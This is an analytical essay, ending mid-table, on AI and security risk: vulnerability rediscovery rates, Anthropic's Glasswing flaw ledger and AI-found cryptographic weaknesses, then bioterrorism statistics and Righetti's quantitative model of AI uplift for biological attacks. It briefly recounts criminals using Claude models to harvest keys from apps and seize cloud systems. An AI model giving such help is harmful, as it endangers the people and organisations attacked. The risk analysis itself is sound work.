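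Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded by calling on governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them. In November 2017 the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which let agencies keep some flaws secret after weighing their intelligence value against the danger of leaving them open. As part of this, agencies must consider how likely somebody else is to find the flaw.

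### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies had estimated that likelihood earlier in 2017, and their results differed by a factor of about three. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, used data on more than 200 secret flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and the Android phone system. It estimated that a second person independently finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

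If the yearly rate stays constant, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw kept secret for five years is 25% using the RAND figure and 56% to 67% using the other study's. An official could reasonably have kept EternalBlue secret based on the first estimate but reported it based on the second.

The studies counted different events. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study counted a flaw as found only when it became public. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports to the software's maker, which can arrive well before a flaw becomes public. They also chose products that many people search at the same time, often for cash rewards, whereas professionals had selected and kept the RAND flaws because they were useful. The RAND rate is therefore the better guide to a well-chosen stockpile, and Herr's higher rate is the better guide to popular software that many people search for flaws.

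Neither study could count people who rediscovered a flaw and told nobody. Spies and criminals are the most likely to keep quiet, so both figures probably underestimate how often an enemy already knows about a secret flaw.

AI has very likely raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw, at least in code that anyone can download. People who run the same model on the same program tend to find the same flaws more often than people working by hand do. The numbers are hard to interpret, though. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and keeps a public ledger of some of the flaws it finds. Garrity found two duplicates in the ledger in early September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to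 Trickle In*, 2026) and 1,654 in an update two months later (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

That increase equals 36% of the entries added in between, far above either 2017 rate. But a duplicate may be either a flaw an outsider had already reported or one that Anthropic's own scans found twice, and only the first is a rediscovery. Calculating a rate comparable to those from 2017 would require dated reports from separate finders.

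### Whether obscurity still protects systems on the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* that security through obscurity is "no longer viable" because everything connected to the internet is now a potential target. It argued that attackers used to skip systems that were unusual or tedious to understand, but that AI makes such systems easy to understand. The statement is part of an account of data thieves who had used Anthropic's Claude models and whom the company suspected of links to the criminal group ShinyHunters.

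Some details of the case support this. One thief automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. No human team would read that many apps on the chance of finding a key, so a developer who left one in an obscure app used to be fairly safe. Another intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In Swire's model, attempts now take less effort and attackers learn more from each one.

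Attackers are not using a larger share of published flaws, as one might expect if obscurity had collapsed everywhere. Researchers credited AI-assisted discovery with 1,061 flaws in the first half of 2026, and attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Among exploited flaws, the share that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%, but the median delay between publication and known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Garrity concluded that, for now, frontier models seem to help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws first.

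This is decent evidence against a sudden surge of attacks on published flaws, but it doesn't test Anthropic's claim very directly. Keys left in apps, badly configured servers, and programs that a company wrote for its own use don't have CVE numbers. Obscurity provided most of its protection in these places, and thieves could exploit all of them without changing the share of published flaws that are exploited.

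The recorded share of flaws that are exploited also depends on where people look for attacks. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free health-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, and set up decoy copies in seven countries. Attacks began within a day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days on eight flaws. None of the eight was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so without the decoys they might have appeared unexploited.

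The attacks came from only twelve internet addresses, which fits the pattern of a few attackers making many attempts. They began after the flaws became public, so the case shows how quickly attackers act on new disclosures but doesn't show that they could have found the flaws on their own.

Anthropic's statement is thus probably right about systems that were safe only because nobody had the patience to examine them, but it is too strong as a general rule. The company wrote that its cases were not typical misuse, and attackers still leave the great majority of known flaws unexploited. This may be because they have enough easier targets. If so, the systems with those flaws are protected by attackers' choice of targets, which can change faster than the software does.

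### Discovery outruns repair

By May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 possible flaws. The company said finding flaws had become easy compared with fixing them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Many of the people who maintain the software are volunteers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by May, developers had fixed 75 of them, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

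The ledger shows what happened next.

| Anthropic's count | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the flaws it had reported, excluding those found to be duplicates or mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Garrity's complaint that the work of sorting reports is shifting to the maintainers the project promised to help.

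Some of the reports do not warrant a repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45. By early November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are genuine, but by October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000, and it sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for everything.

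The ledger also leaves out many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch flaws in their own software, and that these patches don't appear in the ledger. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with the help of Mythos, more than the whole ledger records. The bottleneck is worst where a few people maintain widely used code, and much less severe in companies with a large security staff.

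Secrecy is the main protection for the 4,866 reported flaws until somebody repairs them. Finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is ready, which assumes the maker can produce a patch in about that time. When many flaws are waiting for repair, finders must either publish flaws before they are patched or keep a growing stockpile, as the NSA did, though for the opposite purpose. At the rates from the 2017 studies, other people would independently find about 280 to 970 of these flaws within a year. This estimate is too high if many of the reports are mistaken, as they were at curl, and too low if AI has made rediscovery more common.

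Attackers would probably exploit few of these flaws. By November, VulnCheck had attributed the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. At a rate of 1.4%, there would have been about six. However, many of the 442 were new, so attackers may yet exploit more of them. EternalBlue also showed how much damage one exploit can do, so even a small number would not be very reassuring.

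### The dispute over cryptographic weaknesses

In late 2026 AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which is harder to replace than a program. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too difficult to solve without the key. A weakness in the mathematics exposes every system that relies on it, even if the keys stay secret.

According to the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the affair began on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding such discoveries. Five days later, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had first shown drafts to the US government and to outside cryptographers, who found no practical danger to the current standards. Some people complained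 that weeks of secrecy over a harmless result had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, instead blamed the commentators and wished they had waited for publication.

A second set of results remains secret. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the newer, post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

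Three days before the statement, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" and told agencies that handle national security systems to upgrade. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies announced no suspension in their statement. The news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the work continues, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

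The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly while defenders need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

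The best evidence for her view is that two rival companies independently found weaknesses, within months of each other, in mathematics that people had studied for much longer. A third laboratory could probably do the same, even if the first two paused. This evidence is weakened by the fact that both companies have unusually capable unreleased models. A laboratory with less capable models might need another year, which would help organisations that are still replacing their encryption a great deal.

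Secret findings can be stolen, as happened with EternalBlue, and CBS News raises the possibility that hackers could steal them from the companies. Every competent cryptographer also learns from a warning that there is something to find. Before Anthropic's lattice papers came out, one man who knew about them posted a scrambled version of a title, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning.

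A software patch protects a computer from the day its owner installs it, but new encryption doesn't protect messages that a spy recorded before the upgrade. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Every month before the upgrade adds to what they may eventually read, whether or not the weakness is public.

The research has already helped defenders, since the companies would otherwise have kept to a replacement timetable several years longer. Further research into attacking the old systems would help less, because the decision to replace them has been made and each new method could be stolen. Research into attacking the post-quantum standards about to replace them is much easier to justify, because a flaw found in 2027 would still leave some organisations time to choose something else.

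## Biological and chemical attacks by non-state groups: how many and how severe

Terrorists have used biological weapons so rarely that a single incident accounts for nearly all the recorded injuries. The Global Terrorism Database, the largest record of terrorism, lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles it from public sources such as news reports and legal documents.

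Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the database for every attack with a biological weapon between 1970 and 2019. They found 33, which killed 9 people and injured 806. Twenty-one of the attacks took place in the United States, and no other country had more than three.

These attacks made up about 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. Because the percentage is a share of terrorist attacks, it measures how rarely terrorists choose biological weapons, not how often people who could make such a weapon use one. That second rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people could make one.

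### Why the counts differ

Another search of the same database for the same fifty years gives 38 biological attacks, 15% more than the first search. Both counts round to 0.02% of all attacks in the database. The difference most likely comes from choices that START leaves to users.

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) includes only intentional violence, or threats of it, by someone other than a state. The act must also meet two of three conditions: it had a political, economic, religious or social goal; it aimed to coerce or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; and it fell outside what the laws of war allow. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), the compilers prefer to include borderline cases and let users filter them out. START's *Using GTD* adds that an entry can list up to three types of weapon, so a search that checks only the main one will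 miss some attacks. START also revises old entries when new evidence appears, so the same search can give different results a few years later.

The database has no entries for 1993, so it omits the anthrax that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released in Tokyo that June. The original records for that year went missing before START took over the database, and START's staff later found sources for only about 15% of the estimated attacks.

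START later built a second database for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events. It begins in 1990 and covers plots and attempts to obtain a weapon as well as attacks. *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal* notes that most discussion had relied on speculation or a few famous cases, and that older datasets usually treated all sources as equally reliable.

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 recorded events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of the 284 involved a biological weapon. Every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing. Toxins cannot spread from person to person as an infection can.

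Binder's percentages imply that about half of the chemical events led to an attempted attack (237 of 456), compared with about a fifth of the biological ones (28 of 132). We would expect this difference if biological weapons are harder to make, but it doesn't prove that they are, because police may find biological plots earlier, and the plotters in 51 events looked into both kinds of weapon.

Chemical attacks also far outnumber biological ones in the older database. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found 353 chemical attacks there, about ten times the biological total. The yearly number of chemical attacks reached 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five in 2020 and 2021.

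| Database | Years | What it counts | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 for biological, 1970–2021 for chemical | Terrorist attacks and attempts | 33 or 38 | 353 |
| START's newer database, all events | 1990–2020 | Attacks, plots and attempts to obtain a weapon | 123 | 434 |
| START's newer database, attacks only | 1990–2024 | Attacks and attempts | 28 | about 237 |
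| START's criminal database, attacks only | mainly 2014–2023 | Attacks and attempts without a political motive | 9 | 39 |

The casualty figures depend even more on such choices. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 19 deaths and 59 injuries from biological events in the newer database up to 2020. The older database records 806 injuries because it includes a mass poisoning in Oregon in 1984, six years before the newer one begins.

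Tin, Cheng and colleagues also report 0.15 deaths per biological attack. They divided the 19 deaths by all 123 biological events, most of which never became attacks. Dividing by Binder's 28 attacks instead gives about 0.7, which is still low.

Across all weapon types, they count 980 deaths, while Binder counts 546 over a slightly longer period. The difference is probably because Binder counts only deaths caused by the chemical or biological agent itself, not those from bombs or guns used in the same attack. Even the higher figure averages only about 32 deaths a year worldwide.

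### What the databases leave out

Including hoaxes can change the count a great deal. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of between 0.35 and 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year, and notes that many of the events on such lists were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. One list it describes has 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Hoaxes belong in an estimate of how often people threaten to use biological weapons, but they don't help in estimating how often people can carry out such a threat.

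The Global Terrorism Database excludes plots that never reached an attempt. The newer database includes those that became public, but according to Binder, the number of foiled and abandoned plots seems to rise and fall with police enforcement. A group that considered a biological weapon but gave up and told nobody would not appear in either database.

Openness also varies by country. More than a third of the individuals in START's database of offenders operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the relative transparency of American courts. A single government announcement can account for most of a country's entries. Chinese authorities attributed 22 events in 1998 to one group, and these are all but two of China's entries for 1990 to 2024. The older database appears to contain only one attack by that group.

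Neither of START's terrorism databases is meant to cover crimes without a political or similar motive. For this reason, the newer one is missing four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012. Binder's team came across so many ordinary crimes that it started a separate database for them. Its 71 events, mostly from one decade, injured at least 3,180 people and killed 64. The terrorism database records 5,845 injuries over 35 years, so counts that leave out crime greatly understate how many people chemical and biological attacks hurt.

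Binder writes that some criminals caused large numbers of casualties without intending to, through ignorance or indifference, for example when an attacker harmed the public to damage an employer or a business rival. The offender database also contains 12 individuals, all with criminal motives, who each killed at least five people and together killed 203. Binder found evidence of advanced education for only one of them.

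None of these counts include state programmes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed 66 people, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*. The accident killed seven times as many people as the 33 terrorist attacks in the 2022 count combined, and Russia's president did not admit the cause until 1992. States have also used such weapons deliberately. During the Second World War, the Japanese army poisoned more than 1,000 wells in Chinese villages to study outbreaks of cholera and typhus.

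Most of these gaps make the counts too low, but some affect the argument from low rates more than others. Missing hoaxes and abandoned plots matter little for an estimate of past deaths. The missing crimes matter more, because they are evidence that people with modest skills can hurt many others when a dangerous substance is easy to obtain.

### Oregon, 1984

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election. At least 751 people fell ill, and nobody died.

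Those 751 people are 93% of the 806 injured in all the biological attacks that Tin and colleagues found. Leaving out Oregon lowers the average from 24 injuries per attack to fewer than two. An investigator looking at this record in 1983 would have concluded that biological attacks hardly ever hurt anyone.

Tin and colleagues concluded that bioterrorism can cause mass injuries "unmatched by conventional weapons". Their data support this weakly, since only one attack injured hundreds of people, while hijacked aircraft injured thousands on 11 September 2001. The claim is better understood as a judgement about what biological weapons could do.

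Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025) conclude in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* that even a small organisation with limited resources can do harm on this scale if its members are sufficiently motivated. But the attackers had an easier task than a group that wants to kill, because they chose an illness that most healthy adults survive and did not need it to spread between people. The Oregon attack therefore shows that an unsophisticated attack can make many people ill, but not that a similar group could have killed them.

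The case also shows how an attack can go unrecorded. Health investigators at first blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The real cause emerged about a year later, after the movement's leaders fell out and began to accuse each other. If they had not fallen out, the largest biological attack in the Global Terrorism Database might have been recorded as ordinary food poisoning.

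### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was an apocalyptic cult with thousands of members, a lot of money and its own scientists. In the early 1990s it released anthrax and apparently also botulinum toxin, with no known harm to anyone. Neighbours noticed a foul smell during the 1993 anthrax release in Tokyo, but there were no infections. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that experts are still unsure why the attacks failed. Possible reasons include production mistakes, poor delivery, and material that was harmless or too weak.

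The cult did much more damage with sarin, a nerve agent, killing more than 20 people in attacks on the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, an article on emergency preparedness, reports about 500 people injured in Matsumoto and 5,500 in Tokyo.

The injury figures are uncertain, because many people who went to hospital in Tokyo had mild symptoms or none. START's newer database must use a lower number. Tin, Cheng and colleagues report 6,612 injuries across the ten countries with the most events, including Japan, and about 2,000 of those were in Iraq. That leaves at most about 4,600 for all attacks in Japan combined.

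People cite Aum on both sides of the argument about obscurity. The cult had far more money and scientific training than most terrorist groups and still could not make a biological weapon work, which suggests that the barriers were high. But it tried repeatedly, and when its biological weapons failed, it turned to chemical weapons and succeeded. The chemist who led that work had a master's degree, as a great many people do.

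Aum's failures protected people only briefly because the police did not learn of them in time. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators suspected a local resident whose wife was among the victims. The cult remained free to attack Tokyo nearly nine months later.

The databases record the cult's biological efforts poorly. The 2022 count of biological attacks has a single entry for Japan, though Aum alone made several attempts. A researcher using the databases to estimate how often determined groups try and fail would miss most of Aum's attempts, the best-known example.

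Binder finds that, apart from the Chinese reports of 1998, attacks were concentrated in three periods. Aum was behind those in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq those in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, those from 2014 to 2017. A yearly average hides this pattern. The number of attacks in a given year seems to depend mostly on whether one of the very few groups interested in such attacks is active.

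### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Each letter or target can count as a separate attack, which is why anthrax is the most common agent in the 2022 count and why one suspect accounts for so many of the American entries. Considerably fewer than 33 independent attackers therefore carried out the 33 attacks.

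The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who studied anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The attribution therefore also depends on the FBI's other evidence, and some people still dispute that Ivins was the sender.

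If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, the equipment and legitimate access to the material, so he faced hardly any of the usual barriers. Binder reports that sophisticated biological work by non-state attackers is extremely rare and has been limited to criminal cases involving insiders. Thousands of scientists have had comparable skills for decades, and almost none have used them to attack anyone. This is good evidence that skill alone seldom leads to violence. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if many other people acquired the same skills, because laboratories select, supervise and sometimes vet their staff.

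The letters killed few people but had a large effect on government. Tin, Cheng and colleagues note that the federal biodefence budget was nearly 11 times larger 13 years later. Casualty counts leave out this spending and the fear the letters caused, so an attacker who wants attention may regard an attack that kills five people as a success.

### Explanations for the rarity of attacks

The simplest explanation is that few people want to kill on a large scale. The Rajneeshees, for example, wanted to win an election. Many terrorist groups claim to represent a population and depend on it for money and recruits. A contagious disease would be a poor weapon for them because they could not keep it away from their supporters. The COVID-19 pandemic probably made this more obvious to most groups, although it may have encouraged the few that want a global catastrophe.

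In 1972 a small Chicago group called R.I.S.E. planned to contaminate the city's water. Its founders hoped to kill most of humanity and repopulate the earth with people who shared their views. Aum also wanted mass death. Two cases in half a century suggest that the wish to kill on this scale is rare, but they are a poor guide to how rare, because people who have the wish and see no way to act on it usually leave no trace in a database of plots.

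Another explanation is that most would-be attackers lack tacit knowledge, which even experienced laboratory scientists can struggle to acquire. Aum's record fits this, as does the smaller share of biological plots that reach an attempt.

Binder writes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, but the evidence on their education is thin. START could not find the educational level of 393 of the 541 individuals in its database. Of the other 148, a surprisingly large number, 54, had some postgraduate education. The true share is probably lower, because journalists may be more likely to mention a suspect's education when it is impressive.

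Even a group that recruits skilled people can also fail because of how it is organised. Making a biological weapon involves several kinds of work, and the people doing it need to share results and admit mistakes. A secret group has reasons to keep its members apart, and members who fear a violent leader may hide bad news. Aum murdered members who tried to leave, so a scientist there who suspected that a batch was useless would have taken a risk by saying so.

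Some analysts think a tightly controlled group with a single ideology is better able to produce sophisticated weapons than a loose network of cells. Aum had that structure, which helped the cult buy equipment and persist after failures but may also have damaged its scientific work. A lone expert avoids that problem but has to do all the work.

Unwillingness, lack of practical skill and poor organisation probably all help keep attacks rare. If poor organisation is the main obstacle, the most dangerous new tool would be one that lets a single person do the work of several specialists. If lack of practical skill is the main obstacle, it would be one that helps groups diagnose failed experiments.

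### The preference for simple weapons

Terrorists may also avoid biological weapons because simpler weapons are good enough. A group that wants publicity can get it with knives, vehicles, guns or home-made bombs. It can obtain these cheaply, learn to use them quickly and be fairly confident that they will work. A biological weapon may take years to make, and its makers may not find out that it doesn't work until they use it.

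Abandoned plots are the best direct evidence for this explanation. Binder found 32 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots that the plotters chose to give up, and at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. In Britain in 2016, a couple who had planned to use a toxin decided on a bomb instead. Binder thinks that other successful attackers may have considered unconventional weapons first, but nobody has shown this.

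Groups can also switch from conventional weapons to chemical ones. In 2017 a cell in Sydney dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to get a bomb onto an aircraft. When that failed, its members went back to the chemical plan, and the police stopped them.

Terrorism scholars have recently used the history of such choices to argue that people overestimate the danger from generative AI. They point out that terrorists tend to find new uses for ordinary objects. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA used a cheap Swiss timer that reminded drivers when their parking would expire. They argue that a new technology appeals to terrorists if it meets a need, is easy to get and use, and has the desired effect on an audience. These criteria come from earlier lists that nobody has tested empirically, but they fit many known cases.

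The same scholars note that terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers and television to livestreaming, but much slower to adopt advanced weapons. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without demonstrating a serious ability to use them. Politicians have warned about destructive cyberattacks by terrorists since at least 2009, yet nobody has confidently attributed one to a terrorist organisation. Generative AI can make propaganda and research faster, but the scholars find little evidence that it has given terrorists new ways to attack. They add that exaggerating the danger does harm. It takes officials' time away from likelier attacks, and fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

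This is a good argument about most terrorists and the near future. It explains why groups that could afford a more ambitious attack usually don't attempt one, and it helps correct forecasts that treat every conceivable attack as likely.

But Aum spent years on biological and chemical weapons even though it could have bought or made conventional ones. Its leaders wanted a catastrophe, so weapons that kill a few people at a time were not an adequate substitute. Even if 99 groups out of 100 prefer conventional weapons, that is little reassurance if the remaining group wants to kill as many people as possible.

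Insurgents are another exception. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's newer database, or 43%, took place in or near an active insurgency. Binder finds that insurgent groups have repeatedly turned to chemical weapons over the past 40 years and have become more sophisticated in using them. Insurgents often hold territory and have more money and time than a terrorist cell. They have shown little interest in biological weapons, which Binder attributes partly to limited technical resources.

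The argument from simplicity also depends on how cheap, available and reliable each weapon is, and that can change. Chemistry was easier than biology for Aum in 1994, and a bomb was easier than a toxin for the British couple in 2016. If new tools made biological weapons much easier to produce, then by the same reasoning more terrorists would choose them, even if they were no more ambitious or interested in science than before.

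Nearly every attack in these databases dates from when making an effective biological weapon required rare skills, special access or both. The only evidence about what people do when an attack is easy comes from a few insiders and from crimes with chemicals that anyone could obtain. The chemical crimes are less reassuring than the insider cases, because 71 of them injured more than 3,000 people.

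## How the expected number of attacks changes when the work gets easier

A biological attack requires someone who is both able and willing to carry it out. Suppose that a country has 100 million adults, of whom one in 10,000 could make a biological weapon and one in a million wants to kill on a huge scale. That makes 10,000 skilled people and 100 willing ones. If skill and willingness are unrelated, there is only about a 1% chance that anyone in the country has both. If a new tool then gives the skill to one adult in 100, and the number of willing people stays the same, the expected number of people with both rises to one.

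Before the tool arrived, the country would have had almost no attacks despite its 100 willing people, because hardly any of them also had the skill.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI will weaken this separation between skill and motive. He contrasts a disturbed loner, who may want to kill many people but lacks the skill, with a PhD virologist, who has the skill but is unlikely to have the motive. Transformer quotes his worry that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But in a passage reprinted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he concludes that the danger, added up across millions of people and a few years, amounts to a serious risk of a major attack, with potentially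 millions of casualties.

David Manheim's point that most people do not want to commit terrorism is compatible with Amodei's argument, which requires only that a few do. But the number of willing people still affects the size of the danger. If half as many are willing, a tool that spreads the skill produces half as many attackers.

American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet trained scientists hardly ever attack anyone. But Amodei is worried about people who would never finish a PhD, almost none of whom have ever had the means to carry out an attack.

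### The inputs to Righetti's model

In a 2025 report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Righetti estimated how much such a change would matter. He considered only attacks in which "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make and release a virus. He counted the result as an epidemic if it killed more than 10,000 people within three years. These limits leave out state programmes, groups as large as Aum Shinrikyo's weapons team, and attacks with anthrax, so he regards his results as closer to a lower bound on total biological risk.

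He first estimated that the equipment was affordable to about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. He based these figures mostly on American data about degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world.

The share able to make the virus is much less certain. Righetti estimated that 20% of the PhDs, 1% of the graduates and 0.05% of the others could make a known virus about as complex as influenza, given a working laboratory and no interference from the police. His summary tables give 0.1% for the last group. Some experts he interviewed thought even a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

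Righetti estimated that the number of plotters who keep going halves each time the effort required doubles. Of those willing to spend a month on a weapon, about 32% would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. If a tool cut the work from a year to three months, four times as many plotters would persist to the end, even if it didn't help them in any other way.

People who can make a virus in a good laboratory may still fail outside one, because they have to obtain materials, set up their own workspace and avoid detection. Righetti estimated that 65% of the PhDs among them and 26% of the others would overcome these obstacles. He had no direct data, so he compared several kinds of crime and terrorism and adjusted the results by judgement. He reasoned that anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable in other ways. He writes that he raised the figure for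 non-PhDs to 50% for this reason, but the figure in his table is 26%.

Four of his summary tables label this row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", or similar. This is evidently a mistake, because he defines the input as a success rate and uses it as one in his calculations. If 65% and 26% were the shares stopped, about 230,000 people could currently carry out the work, but he reports 89,000. PhDs would also be the worst at getting past the obstacles, when he expects them to be the best.

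The share who try is the fraction of capable people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. Righetti chose 0.3 per million for PhDs, 0.03 per million for graduates and 0.01 per million for others. For comparison, he looked at past biological plots, assassination attempts and people with extremist beliefs, but he had to judge how similar these were to epidemic terrorism.

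He put the chance that a released virus would cause an epidemic at 20%. He multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounded the result up from 16%. He withheld some of his reasoning because it could help an attacker, so readers cannot fully check the estimate.

Finally, he estimated 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. There is plenty of data on natural epidemics, but nobody knows how closely a deliberate one would resemble them.

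### Baseline and AI scenario

Righetti then imagined an AI that, in a controlled trial, raises by ten percentage points the share of graduates who can make the virus within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. He estimated the risk without any safeguards.

The table gives his inputs, with an arrow marking each one he changed for the AI scenario. Each group's yearly chance of causing an epidemic, in the last row, is the product of these inputs.

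| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Righetti's grade for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% | Low |
| Share of those who get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Share who try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
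| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | **0.12% → 0.23%** | **0.03% → 0.69%** | **0.005% → 0.21%** | |

The baseline calculation for the graduates starts with 20 million people. One per cent of them, or 200,000, could make the virus, and 26% of those, or 52,000, could also get past the practical obstacles. At a rate of 0.03 attempts per million people a year, these 52,000 make 0.00156 attempts a year, or one every 640 years. A fifth of the attempts cause an epidemic, or one every 3,200 years. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the average is 780 deaths a year.

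In the AI scenario, 11% of the graduates could make the virus, and 572,000 people remain after accounting for practical obstacles. They are also twice as willing, so they make an attempt about every 29 years and cause an epidemic about every 146 years. This averages about 17,000 deaths a year, 22 times the baseline.

PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. In the AI scenario, they account for about a fifth of the risk. Most of the added risk comes from people who previously lacked the skill, as Amodei argues.

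Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that graduates and others would become twice as willing to try. Righetti reasoned that more people would try if they knew AI had made success more likely. If willingness stayed the same, the total yearly chance in the AI scenario would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

Righetti's published results come from a simulation. He thinks each range in brackets is 90% likely to contain the true value. The reviewers' figures are medians of estimates from eleven people who had read a draft.

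| | Baseline | AI scenario |
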